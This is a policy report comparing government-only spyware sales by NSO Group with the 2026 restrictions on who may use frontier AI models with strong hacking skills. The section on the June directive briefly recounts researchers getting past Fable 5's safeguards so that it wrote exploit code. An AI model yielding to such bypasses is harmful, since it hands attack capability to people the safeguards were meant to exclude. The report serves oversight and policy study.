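# Restricting powerful AI to vetted government customers: does it reduce harm?

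## What a government-only sales rule is and how it could reduce harm

Under a government-only sales rule, the maker of a powerful tool sells it only to state agencies. The rule is best known from the commercial spyware trade, in which private firms sell police forces and intelligence services software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer or listens through it. In 2026, AI companies and the US government began to limit who may use the strongest AI models. These limits and the spyware rule are both forms of customer-category control, in which access depends on the type of customer, regardless of what the customer then does with the product. The spyware trade offers years of experience with this kind of control.

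NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, has set out the rule in most detail. Its 2021 *NSO Transparency Report* described products "for the sole use of thoroughly vetted and approved governmental agencies". The company's next report, *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023*, adds that their purpose is to prevent and investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. At that point NSO counted 56 customers in 31 countries, including police, intelligence and military bodies. The rule thus limits both who can buy the product and what they can use it for. The vendor can check who the buyer is before the sale, but it has to rely largely on the buyer's promise about how the product will be used.

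In February 2024, France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to curb the misuse of spyware while accepting that it is useful against crime and terrorism. According to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, civil society groups complain that spyware makers use such talks to clean up their reputations.

### What spyware does

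To get into a phone, spyware needs an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in the phone's software. The most prized exploits use zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. According to Berger (2026) in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*, early versions of the spyware Pegasus depended on tricking the target into opening a malicious link, while later versions used "zero-click" flaws in Apple's and Google's phone systems and in WhatsApp, which required no action from the target.

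Once inside the phone, the operator can read encrypted messages, see the phone's present and past locations, and switch on its microphone and camera. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes how the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis was spied on in much the same way with Predator, a rival product. It took him almost five years to get a court ruling that acknowledged the surveillance.

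NSO compares Pegasus to a traditional wiretap because an operator must enter one phone number at a time and the licence caps the number of installations. The comparison is fair for the number of people an agency can watch, but much less fair for the information it can collect. A wiretap captures calls only from the day it starts, while Pegasus can also reach data already stored on the phone.

### A sale, step by step

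Most of what the public knows about vetting comes from NSO itself, so the description below follows the company's own written account.

NSO's compliance staff first score the country from 1 to 100 by combining published indices of press freedom, corruption, rule of law and political stability. They then grade the proposed deal from A to D based on the product, the territory where the agency may use it, the type of agency and the length of the licence. They use the score and grade to classify the deal as low, moderate or elevated risk, or to rule it out. NSO does not deal with countries that score below 25 (the threshold was 20 until 2021), and it keeps a list of 58 countries to which it will not sell. For the rest, staff search the local press, study the country's surveillance law and question the customer, and in riskier cases they hire outside investigators. A management committee decides,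 and a board committee can veto elevated-risk deals. From 2021 to the end of 2023, NSO turned down about 10% of new opportunities on human rights grounds, or roughly 35% by value.

The seller next needs an export licence, which is a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. Berger explains that under Israeli law, a firm needs a general licence to trade in defence goods and then a specific one for each sale. The Defense Export Controls Agency, part of the Israeli defence ministry, makes its own assessment of the buyer, and the importing government must sign a declaration about how it will use the product. An article in The Jerusalem Post, based partly on talks with senior NSO staff, reports that the agency permits sales only to national bodies such as intelligence services and police forces. Selling only to governments is therefore a legal condition for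 an Israeli firm as well as a company policy.

The contract defines which serious crimes (trafficking, violence, child pornography, financial and organised crime) and which threats to national security justify an operation. It expressly states that embarrassment to the government is not such a threat. It also forbids targeting people for their political opinions, and requires the customer to report misuse and cooperate with any NSO investigation. NSO concedes that there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can enforce against a sovereign state.

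Then the vendor installs the system. According to Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), the dashboard and the servers that store the captured data are in the customer's country, often in a server room at the agency's headquarters. The FBI, which bought Pegasus around 2019 and says it never used it in an investigation, had its servers in New Jersey. NSO itself writes the exploits and runs the relay servers that hide where an attack comes from. A sale can also involve intermediaries. Forbidden Stories' *Codename "Morgan"* describes Morocco's purchase, which included demonstrations in Rabat in 2017, training at NSO's headquarters and an intermediary from the United Arab Emirates.

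After a sale, the agency's own staff choose the targets. In a 2021 statement to journalists, reproduced in OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, NSO said it "does not operate the systems that it sells to vetted government customers". It does set limits on each customer's system, such as the territory it covers, and can shut the system down remotely with a "kill switch". The system logs every operator's actions, but NSO can inspect the log only with the customer's permission.

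How much the vendor sees is disputed. On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's former government had collected with Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company has said for years that it cannot see what its customers collect. Some months earlier, the head of Amnesty's Security Lab said he knew of no public evidence that NSO reads the captured data, but he pointed out that the company acknowledges a remote channel for technical support, which customers must approve and which seems to give NSO extensive access to their servers (OCCRP, *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says*). So "we do not operate it" may be true of choosing targets, but it understates how much the system depends on its maker.

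### How customers get an AI model

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its maker. Most customers of the leading companies instead have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model that stays on computers the provider controls. The provider can log each request, block some of them and close an account.

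Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual safeguards against users who mean harm. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests and try to make that training withstand "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get around it. They monitor use through human reviewers or programs that estimate how likely an exchange is to be harmful. They can restrict a dangerous capability to vetted users and purposes. They also guard the model's weights against theft, for instance by limiting how many employees can access them. Removing the dangerous capability would make much of this unnecessary, but according to the paper, that has so far proved technically elusive and may also impair good uses. If developers cannot remove the capability, vetting the people who ask for it becomes more attractive.

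Refusals can also block legitimate work. A security tester may ask for a working exploit to prove that a client's system is open to attack, and a thief may send the same request word for word. Providers can therefore give approved users a version that refuses less, either by training a separate variant or by loosening the filters on their accounts. They then rely partly on vetting, instead of refusals, to prevent misuse, so a mistake in vetting does more harm.

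Agencies that handle state secrets cannot send them to an ordinary commercial service. A provider can instead supply a model to run on the government's own classified systems, which have no connection to the public internet. How much the provider can still see there depends on the contract and on whether any of its staff have clearance, and it may be nothing.

Finally, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. Users with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copies, so any rule about customers has to take effect before the weights are published.

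Providers that choose their customers rely on know-your-customer checks, a banking term for checks of a customer's identity and purpose before and during a sale. NSO does elaborate checks before a sale, using country scores and interviews. Spyware vendors are weak at checking during the sale, because NSO, by its own account, can't see what its customers do in real time. The provider of a hosted model can compare a customer's stated purpose with the requests that customer sends.

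### Three rules that people confuse

Selling only to governments is one way to restrict a product to trusted customers. It excludes every private buyer but doesn't, on its own, limit which governments can buy.

Requiring a government to approve each customer is different from selling only to governments. Under an approval rule, such as export licensing, an official decides on each customer, and customers can be of any kind, including private companies. The approving state also has interests besides preventing abuse. For example, Berger cites reports that Israel used access to Pegasus in its diplomacy with the United Arab Emirates.

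If the rule lets the vendor approve customers, the vendor draws up the list and can remove names from it. The vendor knows its product best, but it also loses the revenue from every customer it refuses.

A sale of Pegasus has to satisfy all of these rules, which is one reason people treat them as a single rule, but a buyer can satisfy some and not others. NSO reports that the Israeli authority refused some of its licence applications, and that the company itself ended dealings with some customers who held valid licences. The AI restrictions of 2026 began as company-run lists, and officials later helped choose the names. A trusted partner on such a list, meaning an organisation chosen to use a new model before the public can, may well be a private firm. Evidence about police forces and spy agencies as customers therefore applies to the AI lists only to the extent that those lists admit the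 same kind of customer.

### What the rule has to change

Under a government-only sales rule, a vendor that could sell to anyone chooses to sell only to approved state agencies. Whether this reduces total harm depends on three quantities.

One harm is abuse by admitted users, such as a police force that reads a reporter's messages to find a source. Abuse needs a wider definition here than AI developers tend to use. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user intends and the developer does not, which excludes any harmful government use that the developer has agreed to. This report includes such use because the developer's consent does not reduce the harm to the person under surveillance.

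Another is misuse by excluded users who get the capability anyway. They may get it through leakage (theft, resale, shared access or copying) or find a substitute, a product from another source that does much the same. The rule reduces harm only when it prevents misuse, so it doesn't help if a criminal buys an equivalent tool elsewhere.

Finally, some protection is lost because the rule excludes some people who would have used the tool well, such as hospital security staff who would have found and fixed a flaw in their systems before an attacker came.

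Excluding private buyers does not reduce abuse by the government agencies that can still buy, because those agencies would have been customers under open sale too. Their abuse falls only if sellers also refuse the governments likely to commit it, which depends on whether vetting can identify them.

A country's general reputation may not be enough. Berger notes that at least fourteen of the European Union's 27 member states have bought spyware, and a committee of the European Parliament found that some of them had misused it or deployed it without a proper legal framework. Most of those countries would presumably have passed a screen based on scores for press freedom and the rule of law. A score also describes a country at one moment, but an agency keeps its system after the government or the agency's own leadership changes. NSO repeats its checks at least once a year for this reason, but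 writes that even the most rigorous vetting and contracts are "no guarantee" of responsible use.

The same rule can affect spyware and AI models quite differently. Firms build spyware to intrude, and private buyers have hardly any lawful use for a tool that takes over a stranger's phone, so excluding them gives up little protection. A general AI model has many uses, and even its most dangerous skills can be used for defence. Berger describes a zero-day flaw as essentially a piece of information, which one person can exploit and another can repair. Spyware gives its buyer only the means to attack, while a model that is good at finding flaws gives its user the information itself. Shah and colleagues want defenders to use AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers who get such a model can do less damage with it. An access rule that excludes defenders therefore gives up some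 protection, which was hardly a concern in the spyware trade.

The products are also delivered differently, which affects who holds the records of their use. An agency that uses Pegasus keeps those records itself, so a spyware vendor that has misjudged a buyer may learn of it from news reports. The provider of a hosted model has a record of what customers asked and therefore has the means to notice misuse. It loses much of that advantage when it installs the model on a government's classified systems, which puts it in a position close to NSO's.

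## How access to the strongest AI models was restricted in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to organisations it selected. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company worried large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks would become more likely. A week later OpenAI, its main rival, expanded its own access programme, and US agencies had to apply to it much as companies did. By July, according to press reports, government officials were deciding who got access.

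### The companies' own lists

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to use the model for defensive security work on their own systems and on open-source code. They had hosted access, directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover members' use.

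On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. Anthropic therefore selected applicants mainly by how much damage a breach of their systems would do and how well they could protect their access. NSO, by contrast, vets buyers mostly for whether they will abuse its product.

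OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. On 14 April it expanded the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 retrained to refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes several tiers. Customers who pass an identity check get fewer refusals from the existing models. Those who provide further evidence that they are defenders can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can, for example, analyse a compiled program for weaknesses without its source code. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, and said it was expanding the whole programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also warned that it might limit uses it could not see, such as those by customers whose agreements bar it from keeping records of their requests.

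Both companies approved the customers for their programmes, but in different ways. Anthropic drew up a short list of important organisations. OpenAI wanted to use published criteria and, eventually, automated checks, because it thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

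Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI mostly restricted what its models would help with. The difference is clearest in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, which introduced a successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The new version was mainly more permissive, and OpenAI wrote that it was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already public.

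In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for working code that exploits a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a safer alternative, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the same model provides the exploit for use in a test environment but refuses to try it on a live internet address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that, and OpenAI reserves it for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's own systems, with stronger verification and closer monitoring.

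### How government applicants got in

About a week after GPT-5.4-Cyber came out, OpenAI demonstrated it in Washington to roughly 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, which cites a person familiar with the process, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI was also working with state governments and began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so they could be vetted and sign up.

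Applicants therefore did not have to be governments to get access, and being a government was not enough. A spyware vendor first asks whether the buyer is a state, whereas OpenAI asked whether the applicant defended computer systems. In its April and May announcements, OpenAI described no equivalent of NSO's country scores for press freedom or the rule of law. This test may be reasonable for a water utility, but it is less clearly enough for an intelligence service, which may well have staff who break into networks as well as staff who defend them.

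Glasswing also had government users. Axios counted around 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview in April, at least two of them federal. It also reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects classified networks, was testing the model, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

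### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary three-step process for AI developers.

The process starts with a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' hacking skills. Agencies were to build the benchmarks and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting other officials. The NSA is also a prospective user of these models. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate". Because the benchmarks test only cyber capabilities, they would not cover a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of pathogens.

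If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, but the administration shortened the period after industry representatives argued that it would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", a phrase that seems to count the government as the first such partner, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The public would get the model after those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access.

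The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The stated purposes are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The order doesn't set out how to select partners or let a company that is left out appeal. One of its general provisions also rules out any new right that a court could enforce against the government.

Under a further clause, nothing in the section creates a power to require a licence or advance clearance for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep the powers they already have under other laws, including export control.

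On paper, the order left the vendor in charge of approving customers and gave officials a say in the list. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, note that the order contains no penalties for staying out, but that a company that declined might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or in being chosen as a trusted partner itself. That is a real incentive, because the leading developers all want to sell to the government. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly.

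Parts of the administration's policy encouraged wider access. The same order told the US cyber defence agency, CISA, to help government agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days later Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum did not ask developers to withhold those models from anyone else.

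### The June directive against foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release.

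This was an unusually blunt way to control access by customer category. The government excluded customers by nationality rather than reviewing them one by one, as an export licensing office does. The provider could not observe nationality, so in practice the restriction excluded Americans as well. Hosted access made it possible to do this within hours.

The government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The models tested included Claude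 Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own smaller models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). If Stamos and Anthropic are right, the directive withheld very little from foreign attackers, who could have used another public model.

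On 30 June the government lifted the controls on who could use Fable 5, and the model returned the next day to all users, including foreign ones. Anthropic had changed what the model would do by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

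### Two limited releases on 26 June

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a few partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a limited preview. The company had planned to open the model to everyone at once, but said it was limiting access at the government's request. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and others.

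The Associated Press described the arrangement in stronger terms. In a story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), it reported that the administration approved the roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. The public record does not fully establish whether each customer needed officials' approval or was only on a list shared with them. On 9 July OpenAI opened the model to the public after the administration had approved a broad launch (Quartz, 2026), so the government had the final say on at least the timing.

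Mythos 5 also came back in part on 26 June, hours after OpenAI's announcement. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations, which Anthropic described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. There is little doubt that the government controlled access in this case, because the controls were still in force and Anthropic needed permission. For the next few days, these organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, the version Anthropic had built to be safe for the public. That makes sense only if officials trusted the chosen customers more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

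### Officials begin to choose the customers

On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported that the administration was taking over the choice of who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two outlets that relayed the story differ on how far this had gone. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, already required government approval. Quartz (2026) described the change as still under way, and wrote that a new programme called Gold Eagle "would" give a central government body authority over which partners got access. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Both articles rely on CNBC's anonymous sources, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

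If the report is accurate, in July the government took over customer approval from vendors, who had been deciding with advice from officials. Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. The June order required an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but assigned it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, so choosing customers would considerably expand its role.

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. On 4 August the administration presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The models covered, the thresholds and the identities of the trusted partners remained secret. *White House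 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) noted that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Official limits on who can use a model therefore fall mainly on companies that don't release their weights.

The partner list became a source of dispute. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports confusion about the programme. A company that cannot find out why it is excluded will struggle to correct a mistake, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials select for security skills or for political favour. Even NSO, which is not known for openness, publishes the minimum score a country needs before it will sell there.

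*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the steps since June together amount to licensing without a law, though no single step does. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. But OpenAI might have accepted anyway, because it had its own reasons to want good relations with Washington and a quick route to a full launch.

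US officials have also reportedly asked to review new models before the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests them. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch. The request applies to testing before release and doesn't determine who may buy a model, but it would make even a close ally wait longer for early access.

On 29 September, AI companies signed with Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Its first deadlines concern the companies' own controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027.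 These measures apply whatever the type of customer, so they fall outside the three gates.

### Were any of these products for governments alone?

None of the restricted releases described above was for governments alone, and most of the organisations admitted were companies. Every named launch partner of Glasswing was a company except the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. Anthropic described many of the members it added in June as vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Trusted Access for Cyber was also open to individual security researchers, and OpenAI expected them to outnumber the teams. The 20 or so early customers for GPT-5.6 Sol are the least certain case, because nobody has published their names.

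Some AI companies sell government-only products as a separate line of business. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, and limited access to people working in classified environments. The Center for American Progress refers to a contract under which OpenAI provides AI services on the Pentagon's classified systems. These arrangements are the closest to NSO's, but they do not restrict the underlying technology to governments, because both companies sell closely related models to the public.

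### How long the restrictions lasted

The restrictions on whole models were short. The longest-lasting limits applied to versions that refuse less.

| Model | Start of restriction | Who controlled access | What the public could use, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic | Fable 5, a later model with strong safeguards, from 9 June |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4, the less permissive version, already available |
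| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Anthropic; from 12 June, the US government as well | Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | US government | The model itself, from 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | OpenAI, with government involvement | The model itself, from 9 July |

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview kept its lead for longer, though how much longer depends on which model counts as its equivalent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and in early May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described it as matching Mythos's capabilities. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more measurable, because OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws,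 while producing about a third as much text. The public got Sol three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

In its June expansion announcement, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's model, Sol, arrived sooner and had safeguards, so it would refuse ordinary users many of the requests that a Glasswing member could make. A criminal who wanted the same help had to get past those refusals, find another model or obtain an approved user's access.

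## The arguments for restricting access to trusted customers

People who support restricted access agree that some tools are too dangerous to sell to everyone, but they disagree about what makes a customer trustworthy. Some think the most dangerous capabilities should be reserved for governments and those they approve. Others think access should depend on what customers want the capability for, how they behave and how much protection they can provide with it, whoever they are. The AI restrictions of 2026 drew on both ideas.

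### The case for governments and those they approve

No single document makes this case in full, but officials and spyware makers have each made parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Some capabilities would cause grave harm if anyone could buy them.
2. States need these capabilities to investigate serious crime and defend their networks, and the law gives them powers to do so that private persons lack.
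3. State agencies answer for their conduct to courts, legislatures and eventually voters.
4. They have long experience of keeping secrets.
5. They are few enough for a seller or a licensing authority to watch.
6. Therefore, such capabilities should go to governments, and beyond them only to customers that a government has approved.

The legal argument is the strongest. A detective with a warrant may search a suspect's phone, while a private citizen who breaks into the same phone usually commits a crime, even with a good motive. Executive Order 14409 reflects this difference. It invites developers to give federal agencies early access to models with strong hacking capabilities, and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally.

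Spyware makers argue mostly that police need their products. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) argues that encrypted messaging lets terrorists, traffickers and paedophile rings "go dark", and that police have struggled to keep up. The company credits its products with helping to prevent shootings and suicide bombings, break up trafficking rings and free kidnapped children. One unnamed customer attributed more than 50 arrests of drug traffickers in one year to NSO's Pegasus spyware. If even part of this is true, banning spyware outright would lead to deaths. Selling it only to state agencies would keep that benefit without supplying spyware to gangs or jealous spouses.

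NSO says it also holds customers accountable by requiring a decision-maker outside the agency that operates the system, such as a court, to approve each use under a written national law. Someone other than the official who picks a target then also has to justify it. A private buyer needs no such approval and may face legal consequences only after someone discovers the intrusion.

The arguments about secrecy and the number of customers are more practical. NSO reported 60 customers in 2021, of which 51% were intelligence agencies, 38% law enforcement bodies and 11% military. Such organisations already screen their staff and handle classified material. A small office could keep a file on each of 60 customers, but could hardly do so for the thousands of individuals OpenAI wants to admit to its cyber programme.

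For AI models, officials have mostly argued that the government should see the strongest models early and help choose who else gets them. The executive order's stated reason is that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations that require coordinated action" across agencies. According to the Associated Press, David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and in effect announced a "cyber weapon". Sacks thought the warning had alarmed people, but accepted that there was some truth in it. If a company describes its own product that way, officials have an obvious reason to ask who will have access to it.

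In August, the National Security Agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency defends classified networks and sets the threshold for the strongest models. To do either job well, it needs to see what those models can do. It may also know of threats that it cannot describe to a company, which is a reason for officials to have a say in the list of partners.

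Another argument is that somebody has to choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access lets the two companies keep hacking skills from criminals while still making money from those skills, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public. If either an official or a company with something to sell must draw up the list, a voter may reasonably prefer the official. This is probably the best argument for government control of AI access, because it requires only that governments be more accountable than vendors.

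Outsiders can check few of these claims. NSO doesn't name any attack that Pegasus stopped or any country where it stopped one. The company also writes that it doesn't know whom its customers investigate or which plots they are trying to disrupt, so its account of lives saved must rest largely on what customers tell it. Court files could confirm some of the arrests, but only where prosecutors disclosed how they got the evidence.

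NSO Group also reports that, over three years, allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers used Pegasus. That figure counts allegations, and people under secret surveillance rarely know enough to make one. Judging the figure also requires knowing how NSO counted the uses, since it reports having "no visibility" into them.

Technical claims about AI models are much easier to test than claims about the choice of customers. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can reproduce it, and outside experts could examine the research behind the June directive against Fable 5. But the government has kept its criteria for choosing customers and its list of partners secret.

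The case for restricting access to vetted governments depends on several conditions. Courts and legislatures must learn of misuse often enough to deter it, and vetting must identify the governments that would abuse the tool. Agencies must keep what they buy from leaking, and excluded buyers must be unable to get something nearly as good elsewhere. For the AI lists, officials must choose partners for their value to security, not their political connections.

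### The case for purpose and conduct

The rival view is that a provider should ask what a customer intends, check whether its later requests fit that purpose, and give priority to customers who can protect the most people. The same skills can be used for attack and defence, so knowing whether a customer is a state or a company is not enough to tell how it will use them. Companies, hospitals and volunteers write and run much of the software that attackers target, so a list of governments alone would leave out many of the people who have to repair it.

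Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an early version of a procedure for vetting users in April 2025. The developer first decides which uses justify access to a dangerous capability by weighing the ways people could misuse it against its benefits. An applicant then submits a statement of intended use, much as university scientists submit plans for hazardous biological research to a review committee. The developer could also ask for government-issued identification, check press reports and lists of known terrorists, and review the applicant's past requests to its models.

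The checks continue after approval. The developer compares the customer's requests with the stated purpose and looks for warning signs that banks use, such as a sudden jump in activity, a change in who owns the account or a connection from a sanctioned country. It also penalises attempts to evade monitoring, as US law does in banking. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and when customers began splitting payments to stay below that limit, the law made this a crime. A customer who wants to retrain the model might have to let the developer review the training data, because retraining can add dangerous skills.

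The paper also suggests two ways to avoid vetting everyone. A model could be open to all and check permission only when a request involves the dangerous capability, so someone using it to write letters would never be checked. Alternatively, the public could use a model that lacks the capability, while approved users reach the full version through a separate, secured connection. Shah and colleagues call access control for AI an emerging field with many unexplored options. They describe no check for whether the applicant is a government.

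*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also uses biology as a model, where scientists need a justification and authorisation to obtain hazardous materials. It adds that identity checks make bans more effective, because a banned user must pass verification again, which makes repeated attempts at misuse harder.

### Differential access, a plan for ranking defenders

The most detailed version of this view is differential access, a cybersecurity strategy that appeared in June 2025. Its premise is that developers usually decide whether to release a capability by asking how attackers might use it, and seldom ask whether important defenders could adopt it safely. Some defenders therefore go without tools they could have used well. Meanwhile, attackers may use an open model just behind the best ones, steal a better one or, if they work for a foreign intelligence service, build their own. The strategy's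 term for this danger is "offensive overhang", meaning that a form of attack already exists but most defenders have had no chance to prepare for it.

The strategy offers developers three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest capabilities, such as those that open models already have | Everyone, with discounts, early access or technical help for chosen defenders | Attackers benefit too, and oversight is weak |
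| Manage access | Medium and higher risks | Verified users, with more freedom for those who earn more trust | Vetting is slow and complex, and small organisations may lose out |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give a criminal gang the power of a state | A few selected defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without, so the overhang may grow |

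To choose between them, a developer rates the model's hacking skills on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state). The overall rating is the highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one type of task and 5 at another is rated 5.

The developer then rates potential users on two measures. Criticality is how much damage would follow if the organisation failed, because its software is widely used or it supplies something essential such as electricity. Maturity is how well the organisation protects itself and how readily it could use an AI tool. Every applicant should also meet a minimum standard, which includes having no history of malicious behaviour and having some way to supervise its own use of the model.

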